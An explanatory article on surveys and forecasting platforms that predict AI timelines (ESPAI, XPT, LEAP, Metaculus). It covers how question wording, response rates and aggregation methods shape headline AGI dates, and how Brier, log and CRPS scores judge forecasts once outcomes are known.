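# How well surveys of experts and forecasters predict what happens on AI timelines

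## What the surveys ask and what they could predict

A timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated capability, or gives the probability that it will do so by a certain date. The capability can be narrow, such as winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, or broad, such as doing every job that people do. Forecasters usually call the broad kind artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the definition varies from survey to survey, so a date for AGI means little without the definition used.

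Several organisations now collect these forecasts in bulk. They ask researchers who publish on AI, generalists with a good record of predicting other things, and in one case anyone who signs up on a website. The public usually hears only a single year, the consensus, which is normally the median of a group's forecasts at one time. Judging how well the consensus predicts what will happen is harder than calculating it.

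### Where the forecasts come from

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team has kept the questions almost identical, though in 2023 it expanded the invitations from authors at two venues to authors at six. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The latest answers date from December 2024 but were published only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press. Even the newest ESPAI figures were therefore more than eighteen months old when they appeared.

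Most headlines about the survey come from two of its questions. One asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other about full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could completely take over every occupation. In the fourth round, the researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 but, oddly, of FAOL only by 2098.

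The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took place once, from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, brought together 169 people to predict AI progress, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and to try to persuade one another. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives both to be accurate and to argue persuasively. AI Impacts, by contrast, pays its respondents for taking part.

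The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and puts new questions to a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and people who work on policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Each survey has a theme. In the fourth, the panel forecast how AI would change AI research itself, along with hiring and valuations at technology companies (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 15 minutes for ESPAI.

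Metaculus is a website where forecasters enter probabilities, with no panel or rounds. Its staff write each question in enough detail that everyone can tell afterwards what counts as a yes. The site publishes a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus says its active community has thousands of members.

Many respondents are either domain experts or superforecasters. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions. Most of them finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in some year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Murphy and colleagues note that a smaller number earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters'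 skill held up over several years of geopolitical forecasting, but they were not chosen for knowledge of AI.

### A forecast is a distribution

Suppose a survey respondent gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2090. ESPAI collects answers like this by showing some respondents the probabilities and asking for years, and showing others the years and asking for probabilities.

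Her median is 2045, the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. This is a looser claim than predicting arrival in 2045. She gives a 40 per cent chance to the fifteen years from 2030 to 2045, another 40 per cent to the forty-five years after that, and the last 10 per cent to some date after 2090 or to never. On average, a year in the first period is therefore about three times as likely as a year in the second, so the median isn't her most likely year. Survey organisers report medians rather than averages because a person who allows some chance of "never" has no average year.

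The quartiles are the years by which she gave AGI a 25 and a 75 per cent chance of having arrived. She didn't state them, but drawing straight lines between the points she did state puts them at about 2036 and 2073. The gap of some 37 years is one measure of her spread, and it holds only half of her probability. If AGI had arrived in 2032, she would have been surprised, but her forecast would hardly have been refuted, because the same straight lines give about a 15 per cent chance of arrival by then.

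These terms can also describe a group of forecasters. The consensus is the median of everyone's medians, and the quartiles of those medians show how far people disagree with each other, which readers easily confuse with how unsure each person is. In LEAP, experts forecast what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's central forecast was 18 per cent and the median lower quartile was 9 per cent, a gap that reflects individual experts' uncertainty. LEAP's experts also gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81 per cent and another quarter less than 30, which shows disagreement between experts. Across all the questions that allowed the comparison, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49 per cent of the total variation to uncertainty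 within forecasters and 51 per cent to disagreement between them. A range that shows only how the respondents' medians differ therefore leaves out about half of the group's uncertainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a real distribution for AGI, from the LEAP wave of April and May 2026. The definition is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in it, and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Those figures, however, assume that a majority of the panel will agree at some point before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only 80 per cent.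 Multiply through and the chance by 2050 falls from 50 per cent to 40, while the even-odds date slips to the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the median answer to one question and the median answer to the other needn't come from the same person.)

### Three questions that people run together

"Do the experts get it right?" can mean three things. The first is whether the consensus is close to the outcome. The second is whether outliers, the forecasters who are far from their own group's consensus on the same question, are closer. The third is whether the state of the consensus is itself a signal, so that when nearly everyone is on one side, or the median has just moved a long way, one should expect things to go the opposite way. Treating a lopsided consensus as evidence that the outcome will fall on the other side is a contrarian reading.

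The answers can differ within a single case. Suppose five forecasters predict that a machine will pass some test in 2027, 2033, 2034, 2035 and 2044. Their median is 2034, down from 2040 a year earlier. The machine passes in 2031.

The consensus forecast of 2034 was three years too late. The two outliers missed by four and thirteen years, so a reader who had switched to either of them would have done worse. So would a reader who thought the six-year drop in the consensus was an overreaction and guessed a date later than 2034. The drop was in the right direction but too small. However, four of the five in the group had expected no pass by the end of 2031, so anyone who bet against them simply because they were the majority would have won.

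On its own, that win is weak evidence for betting against the group as a rule. If a group often puts 90 per cent on an event and is right nine times in ten, betting against it loses nine times in ten but still wins occasionally. If the group is right only seven times in ten when it claims 90 per cent, it is overconfident, and a sensible reader will lower its 90 per cent towards 70, which still favours the event. A contrarian reading works as a rule only if the group is wrong more often than right when its members agree most. Evidence that experts are overconfident doesn't establish this much stronger claim.

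### Settled and unsettled outcomes

Answering any of these questions requires known outcomes, which only some timeline forecasts have. Forecasters say a question resolves when its answer is settled by a stated rule. Questions about near-term capabilities, such as whether a model will reach a given score on a published test by a given date, resolve fairly often. One XPT question resolved in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 resolved questions out of the tournament's 172, which cover AI and other subjects. LEAP adds similar short-range questions, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026.

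The questions about when AGI, HLMI and FAOL will arrive have not resolved, and some will be hard to resolve. One XPT question depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and domain experts gave it 9 per cent. The LEAP question depends on what a majority of its panellists think.

We also won't learn much about the accuracy of these forecasts when the early dates pass. Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers in the 2023 round of ESPAI gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027. They therefore thought 2027 would probably end without it. Someone who expected HLMI in 2150 would have predicted the same, so that outcome wouldn't show whose forecast was better.

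All the evidence on how well people forecast AGI is indirect. It comes from how the same people, or similar people, did on nearer and smaller questions, and from how their long-range answers have shifted over time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They point out that experts have no track record on AGI, however well they know today's systems, and that good calibration on short-range questions (a match between stated probabilities and how often things happen) doesn't guarantee accuracy about something unprecedented.

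The XPT partly tests whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters did not share a distinctive view of long-run risk, so one can't simply adopt the view of those who scored well. This doesn't settle the matter for timelines, because the estimates were about risk and not dates. Grace recommends treating the ESPAI answers as rough estimates and doubts that they are highly reliable.

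### Four attitudes to a survey result

Some people who see a survey's date trust the pooled forecast because individual mistakes cancel out in a crowd. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* calls the crowd's judgement "extremely difficult to beat consistently over time", though Metaculus is describing its own product. Others start from the consensus but expect an earlier date, because forecasters in the XPT underestimated progress on AI tests and because heads of the leading AI companies, who presumably see more than outsiders do, have named dates between 2026 and 2029 for human-level or superhuman systems.

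A sceptic discounts the date as hype. Sarma and colleagues offer some support for this view. They note that optimists may be more likely to enter the field, and that one analysis of old predictions, based on limited data, found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. The sceptic can add that the companies making the boldest forecasts are often the ones spending the most on AI.

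The remaining approach is to extend measured trends, such as the computing power used in training or the length of task that AI can finish unaided, instead of collecting opinions. This still requires judgement, since someone has to decide which point on the curve counts as AGI and whether the trend will continue. *My AI Opinions*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that argues partly from such a trend, defines AGI as AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Its quartiles are still eighteen years apart, with a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045.

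## Reading the headline date: wording, respondents and averaging

A survey's date depends partly on what the respondents believe and partly on how the organisers phrased the question, whom they reached and how they combined thousands of answers into one year. ESPAI's 2024 dates for HLMI and FAOL were 2042 and 2098, although the two events are nearly the same, so it isn't obvious that either date represents something the respondents believe. Anyone who trusts a survey's date, shifts it earlier or dismisses it as hype assumes that it does.

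### Tasks and occupations

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL use nearly the same wording. Both exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A machine that could do a surgeon's job counts even if no hospital ever buys it, so neither date is a forecast of when people will lose their jobs.

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, or nearly every one. FAOL should therefore arrive before HLMI or soon after it. But respondents in 2023 put HLMI at 2047 and FAOL at 2116, 69 years later, and in 2024 the gap was still 56 years. The discrepancy dates back to the first survey in 2016, when researchers put even odds on FAOL only after 122 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*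 (2017). The organisers assign respondents to questions at random, so the discrepancy doesn't come from asking different sorts of people. In 2023 they had 1,714 sets of answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, offers some possible explanations, but its authors say they don't know the cause. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who take the possibility of war or a ban on AI seriously might therefore give FAOL a later date, though they would have to expect a great deal of disruption to explain a 69-year gap. The questions leading up to FAOL may matter more. Respondents first date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated. By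 the time they reach the question about all occupations, they have a job that is hard to automate in mind. They may also think of a job as more than its tasks.

The same survey contains a rough third estimate. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because each projection covers a single area, ignores any acceleration, and comes from the same respondents.

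People who know the survey only through citations will probably see the earlier date, for HLMI, and never learn of the later one, for FAOL. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, Adamczewski (2024) checked twenty articles that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Later accounts of a survey can also change its definition. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is much easier to meet than ESPAI's "every task better and more cheaply", yet they attach it to ESPAI's figure of 2047. If a definition is undemanding enough, some respondents will say that AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site,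 reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Some 22 per cent said that it already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. The poll is small and came almost two years after the latest ESPAI answers, so the difference can't be attributed to wording alone. Still, it would be a mistake to put the two results on one chart labelled "AGI".

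### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Half of ESPAI's respondents answer in the fixed-probabilities form, giving years for chances of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half answer in the fixed-years form, giving probabilities, usually for dates 10, 20 and 50 years away. Each respondent keeps the same form for the whole survey.

In 2023, respondents who supplied years put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. The two forms should give roughly the same result, since both collect points on the same curve. The fixed-years form, which asks for probabilities, had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

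The raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, show the same effect without any curve fitting. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median respondent put the 50 per cent point 20 years away. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance at 20 years and reached 50 per cent only at 40 years. The effect also appears when the question is about one job rather than all human work. For retail salesperson, the median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50 per cent chance by 2043, while only about 15 per cent of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50 per cent point later than that.

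People may take the numbers in a question as a hint about which answers are reasonable, so a question that mentions dates decades away could make long waits seem normal. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both forms of the question. It is 24 years after the survey, between the 17 years given by one half of the sample and the 34 given by the other.

This matters most when comparing surveys. If one organiser asks for years and another asks for probabilities, their dates could differ by well over a decade even if the respondents thought exactly alike. Comparing ESPAI rounds is safer because every round uses both forms. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. That is less than the 17-year difference between the forms, but the wording alone can't have produced it, because even the later of the two 2023 results (34 years away) was nearer than the combined 2022 result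 (37 years away).

### Who was asked and who answered

For the 2024 round, the organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at one of five large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. Portfolio reports that the organisers received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The response rate had been 21 per cent in 2016, when they invited 1,634 authors, and 15 per cent in 2023.

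A response rate of 10 per cent isn't unusual for a very large survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 per cent, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect around 10 per cent. The results could still be biased if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. To limit this, the organisers pay respondents about $50 each, send many reminders, and describe the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress.

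In 2023 they also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about 66 per cent of the overall rate. Because only about a tenth of the researchers invited were women, they made up roughly 7 per cent of the sample instead of 10, a shortfall too small to move the consensus much. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84 per cent of the overall rate, and those who answered expected HLMI sooner than others, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the date earlier.

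These checks cover traits that one can look up. Opinions are harder to check, since researchers who think the survey is silly may ignore the invitation and leave no record of their views. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar outcome, 5 per cent, as everyone else. That is reassuring, but a sample can be unbiased on risk and still be biased on dates. All of this evidence comes from 2023, and the lower response rate in 2024 leaves more room for bias.

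The survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey finds its invitees. If these staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as their bosses' public statements suggest, the survey's date is later than a full cross-section of the field would give. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also objects that the 2023 invitations left out the main conferences on AI ethics. It is unclear whether including researchers from those conferences would make the date earlier or later.

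Suppose the consensus were a plain median, and the organisers added enough of the missing company staff to make up a tenth of the sample, all giving very early dates. The new median would be the date now at the 44th percentile of the existing answers (a tenth of the new sample plus 44 per cent of the other nine-tenths makes about half). That is a modest shift unless very few existing answers lie near the middle. But a median gives every respondent equal weight. If company staff know something about unreleased systems that academics don't, their views deserve more weight than their numbers give them, and correcting for response rates would not add that weight.

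### From three points to one date

Each ESPAI respondent provides three points, and the published date comes from a curve through all of them. For every respondent, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. The fitted curve gives that person's probability of arrival by any year. The analysts then take each year in turn and average the probabilities across all respondents:

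F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI arrives by year t, and n is the number of people. The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 per cent, which isn't the same as the median of the individual medians.

For example, Anna, Bill and Cathy each give a probability that starts at zero in 2026 and rises in a straight line, reaching 100 per cent in 2036 for Anna, 2086 for Bill and 2146 for Cathy. Their 50 per cent dates are 2031, 2056 and 2086, so the median of their medians is 2056.

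Averaging the three curves gives a date of 2046, ten years before the median of medians. By then Anna's probability is 100 per cent, Bill's is 33.3 per cent (20 of his 60 years) and Cathy's is 16.7 per cent (20 of her 120 years), which average 50 per cent. The date is earlier because Anna's certainty contributes 33.3 of those 50 percentage points.

If Cathy spread her probability over twelve hundred years instead, the median of medians would stay at 2056, because she would still be the latest of the three, but the date from the averaged curve would move from 2046 to about 2055. Averaging the curves makes the result depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are, which is good if those respondents know something and bad if they entered a large number without thinking. Some ESPAI respondents do give enormous numbers, which is why nobody averages the years themselves. In the fixed-probabilities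 group, the median answer for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310.

Adamczewski changed several of these steps to see what difference they made. One flaw is that a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't in general pass through three points. The fitting method also minimised the squared gaps between stated and fitted probabilities, so it treated a slip from 90 to nearly 100 per cent as minor. In one case a respondent gave a 90 per cent probability by 150 years after the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, which turned a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait into one in five thousand. More than 15 per cent of the fits were extremely poor. Even so, the combined curve barely changed when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points.

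Two other changes had more effect. He took the median probability in each year instead of the mean, and he pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight because he considered them two wordings of one question.

| 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

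(His table has 2110 for FAOL where the published paper has 2116.)

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling HLMI and FAOL, not from replacing the mean with the median. When he kept the two apart, the median of the curves gave nearly the same 50 per cent dates as the mean had. Taking the median mainly narrows the range. In the example above, the averaged curve runs from a 20 per cent chance by about 2031 to an 80 per cent chance by 2082, while the median curve, which is Bill's, runs from 2038 to 2074.

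Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that the pooled date of 2073 is better than 2047, and very low confidence in preferring the median to the mean. Pooling does at least stop people from picking whichever question's date suits them, but if respondents had misread one of the questions, it would blend a sound answer with a faulty one. Averaging many respondents can cancel their individual errors, but not an error caused by the wording, which pushes everyone who answers that question in the same direction.

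He is much more confident about showing how widely the respondents disagree. The middle half gave chances from 1 to 60 per cent for full automation by 2048. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many answers cluster near zero and many others near certainty, so a figure in the middle describes hardly anyone. The published charts can hide this disagreement. Their shaded band is a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average curve, which is narrow because thousands of people took part. A band containing 95 per cent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

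It's worth checking the method before comparing the 2024 date of 2042 with the 2047 in the published 2023 paper, because Adamczewski wrote that the organisers planned to use his code for later rounds. Portfolio gives the 2022 date as 2059, while the 2023 paper gives 2060, which suggests that someone recalculated the series. A one-year difference doesn't matter, but a change from the mean to the median could move the early and late ends of the curve by decades.

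### A vote share that passed for a probability

Sometimes a headline number measures something other than what the reader assumes. The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee, though not quickly. In the rapid scenario, AI can write Pulitzer-quality novels, do years of research in days or weeks, and outperform any human software engineer. Respondents then forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

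The launch post, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario and a 28 per cent chance of the slow one. A reader objected in the comments that this misreported the experts' answers, which were predictions of each scenario's share of a future vote. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win, but that probability can't be calculated from the expected share.

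Two experts can expect the same share of a panel to choose "rapid" while giving rapid progress very different probabilities. Suppose one expert gives it a 10 per cent chance. If it happens, she expects 80 per cent of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 17 per cent to choose "rapid" anyway, because people disagree about what they are looking at. Her expected share is 0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 17, or about 23 per cent. Another expert gives rapid progress a 25 per cent chance but expects only 4 per cent of the panel to choose it wrongly. His expected share is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 4, which is also 23 per cent. The published figure fits both experts, though one thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the other does. The share equals the probability only in special cases, such as when the panel always agrees and is always right.

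One of the report's authors at first defended the presentation, arguing that asking about the panel's later judgement lets the institute score answers and reward accuracy on a question that has no objective measure. That is a reasonable case for asking the question, but the answers still aren't probabilities that the scenario will happen. By December 2025 the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert predicts 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

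Critics also complained that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress and that the survey offered nothing slower. The author replied that respondents were to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. If so, a large share for "slow" could include both people who expect nearly all of that scenario and people who expect AI to stall, and the result doesn't distinguish between them.

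LEAP's AGI question also depends on what the panel later thinks, but it avoids the main error because respondents estimate the chance that a majority will agree.

### Checks to make before using a date

- Find the definition in the survey itself, since summaries sometimes attach the wrong one. Look for a second question about nearly the same event and quote both answers.
- Find out whether respondents supplied years or probabilities, and don't compare dates across surveys that differ on this.
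- Note when the answers came in, who received an invitation, what share replied, and which informed people were never on the list.
- Check how the organisers combined the answers. A median of medians and an averaged curve can be a decade apart with nobody changing their mind.
- Take at least two points from the combined forecast, such as the 20 and 80 per cent dates, along with the range that holds the middle half of respondents. A confidence interval for the average is no substitute.
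- Make sure that a percentage is the chance of an event. It may be a share of votes, of working hours or of something else.

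## Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known

A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong, so judging a forecaster requires several forecasts and a rule for scoring each probability against the outcome. Suppose respondents to a 2021 survey estimated how likely AI was to reach each of five milestones by the end of 2025. Their consensus probabilities were 80, 60, 50, 30 and 10 per cent, and AI reached the first, second and fourth milestones.

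### The Brier score

The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a batch of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong gets 1.

| Milestone | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score | Log score |
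|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| B | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| C | 50% | No | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| D | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| E | 10% | No | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Average | | | 0.19 | −0.55 |

Saying 50 per cent every time would score 0.25 whatever happened, so the consensus did somewhat better than a person who knew nothing. Over half of the consensus's error comes from milestone D.

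According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that forecasters couldn't improve by misreporting their beliefs. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is commonly calculated as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60 per cent chance. If she reports 60 per cent, her expected score is 0.24. If she exaggerates to 100 per cent, it is 0.40. In general, someone who believes q and reports p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if reporting her true belief is the only way for a forecaster to get the best expected score. Counting how often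 a forecaster was on the right side of 50 per cent fails this test, because she gets the same credit for saying 60 per cent as for saying 99.

The q(1 − q) part comes from chance, so even the best forecaster can't remove it, and it is much larger when q is near 50 per cent than when q is near zero. Scores from different lists of questions therefore aren't comparable. If AI reaches only a fifth of the milestones on some list, a person who gives every milestone a 20 per cent chance scores 0.16. That is better than the 0.19 above, even though she has no idea which milestones are easier.

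*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a hundred questions. Half are coin tosses, and half concern events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but cuts her error on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. Yet in AI forecasting, readers may care most about the rare events.

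The score also depends on whether the scorer grades individuals or their combined forecast. If two people say 20 and 80 per cent and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.34, but the score of their average forecast is 0.25.

### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and one who gave no chance to an event that then occurred scores minus infinity (Metaculus, *Scores FAQ*). Some writers, including Waghmare and Ziegel, reverse the sign, so lower scores are better. In the example, the average score is −0.55, compared with −0.69 for always saying 50 per cent.

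The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance instead of 10 gets a Brier score of 0.98 instead of 0.81, and a log score of −4.6 instead of −2.3. The log score is therefore better at separating forecasters who thought an AI breakthrough unlikely from those who thought it almost impossible.

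Under the log score, one mistaken verdict on what happened can outweigh the rest of a forecaster's results. Paleka and colleagues work through a case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent and the judges get a fixed share of verdicts wrong at random. If that share is 5 per cent, their formula implies that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would score best by never reporting less than about 9 per cent or more than about 91, even when the true probability lies outside that range.

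### Calibration

Checking calibration means grouping forecasts by their stated probability and counting how often the events in each group happened. Five milestones are far too few for this, since each group would contain only one. A cruder check is to add up the probabilities, which gives 2.3 expected milestones, compared with the three that happened.

Even a longer list of milestones may reveal little about how well calibrated a forecaster is. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten unrelated milestones a 50 per cent chance will see three or fewer of them happen, or seven or more, about a third of the time.

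A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If one of a hundred cardinals will become pope, a forecaster who gives each of them 1 per cent is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a second forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 per cent to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her front-runners won instead of one in ten. Paleka and colleagues, who use this example, point out that her forecast is plainly more useful. Her Brier score is also better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster (lower is better).

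For numerical forecasts, the equivalent check is whether 80 per cent intervals contain the result about 80 per cent of the time. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast AI results for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the share of 80 per cent intervals containing the result ranged from 57.7 per cent for AI companies' revenue to 87.0 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. More than a hundred people gave intervals for each question, but because they all faced the same outcome, the seven questions with intervals provide only seven tests of calibration.

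### Forecasts of numbers

An interval check ignores how wide the interval was and how badly it missed. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes account of both. The scorer takes every possible result x, finds the forecaster's probability that the result would be x or lower, and applies the Brier formula to it. Adding these up over all values of x gives

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

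F(x) is the forecaster's probability of a result no higher than x, and y is the actual result. The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual result was no higher than x and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Suppose Dan forecasts that the best AI system will score exactly 60 on some benchmark, while Eve spreads her probability evenly from 40 to 80. If the result is 70, Dan's CRPS is 10, the distance by which he missed, and Eve's is 5.8. If the result is 60, Dan's is 0 and Eve's is 3.3. Lower is better, so spreading her probability gives Eve a worse score than Dan when he is exactly right, but a better one when he misses by 10.

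The log score uses only the probability assigned to the actual result. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of two people who predict the number of goals in a football match and assign the same probability to the true number. Their log scores are identical, but the one who put much of her remaining probability on numbers that were far off has a worse CRPS. The CRPS seems fairer for benchmark results, since a forecast of 68 is nearly right if the answer is 70.

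The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is in the same units as the forecast, so averaging a miss of ten percentage points with a miss of ten billion dollars makes sense only after rescaling them. Many organisers publish only the median forecast, so readers can calculate nothing more than its distance from the result.

### From a date to a probability

ESPAI respondents who give years don't supply the probability that a scorer needs. Suppose the consensus gives a milestone a 10 per cent chance within three years and 50 per cent within ten, and someone checks it 5.5 years after the survey. Drawing a straight line between the two points gives

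10 + 40 × (5.5 − 3) / (10 − 3) ≈ 24 per cent

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, simplified by rounding down to the nearest probability that respondents had stated, in this case 10 per cent. He acknowledges that estimating a full distribution would have been better. If a survey's published results give only the median, here ten years, one can assume the same chance every year, which makes the probability within 5.5 years 1 − 0.5^(5.5/10), or about 32 per cent.

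These three readings of the same opinion have Brier scores of 0.57, 0.81 and 0.47 if the milestone has happened, and 0.06, 0.01 and 0.10 if it hasn't. On a short list of milestones, the choice of method could easily change the overall score by more than the difference between 0.19 and 0.25, the score for giving every milestone a 50% chance.

### Which milestones to include

Scoring only the milestones whose forecast dates have passed leaves out every milestone that arrived well ahead of its date. Suppose the consensus in 2020 expected five milestones around 2022 and another five around 2032, which works out as a 70 per cent chance by 2026 for each of the first five and 30 per cent for each of the others. By 2026, AI has reached two of the first five and three of the second. Someone who scores only the first five finds two successes where the forecasts implied 3.5, and concludes that the experts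 were too optimistic. Across all ten, the forecasts implied five successes and there were five. The experts were right about the overall pace but wrong about which milestones were more likely to come early, so their Brier score is a poor 0.33.

Scoring only the milestones that AI has reached makes even a calibrated forecaster seem to have badly underestimated AI. If she gives a hundred milestones a 20 per cent chance each, about twenty will happen, and anyone who looks only at those twenty will see that she thought each was unlikely.

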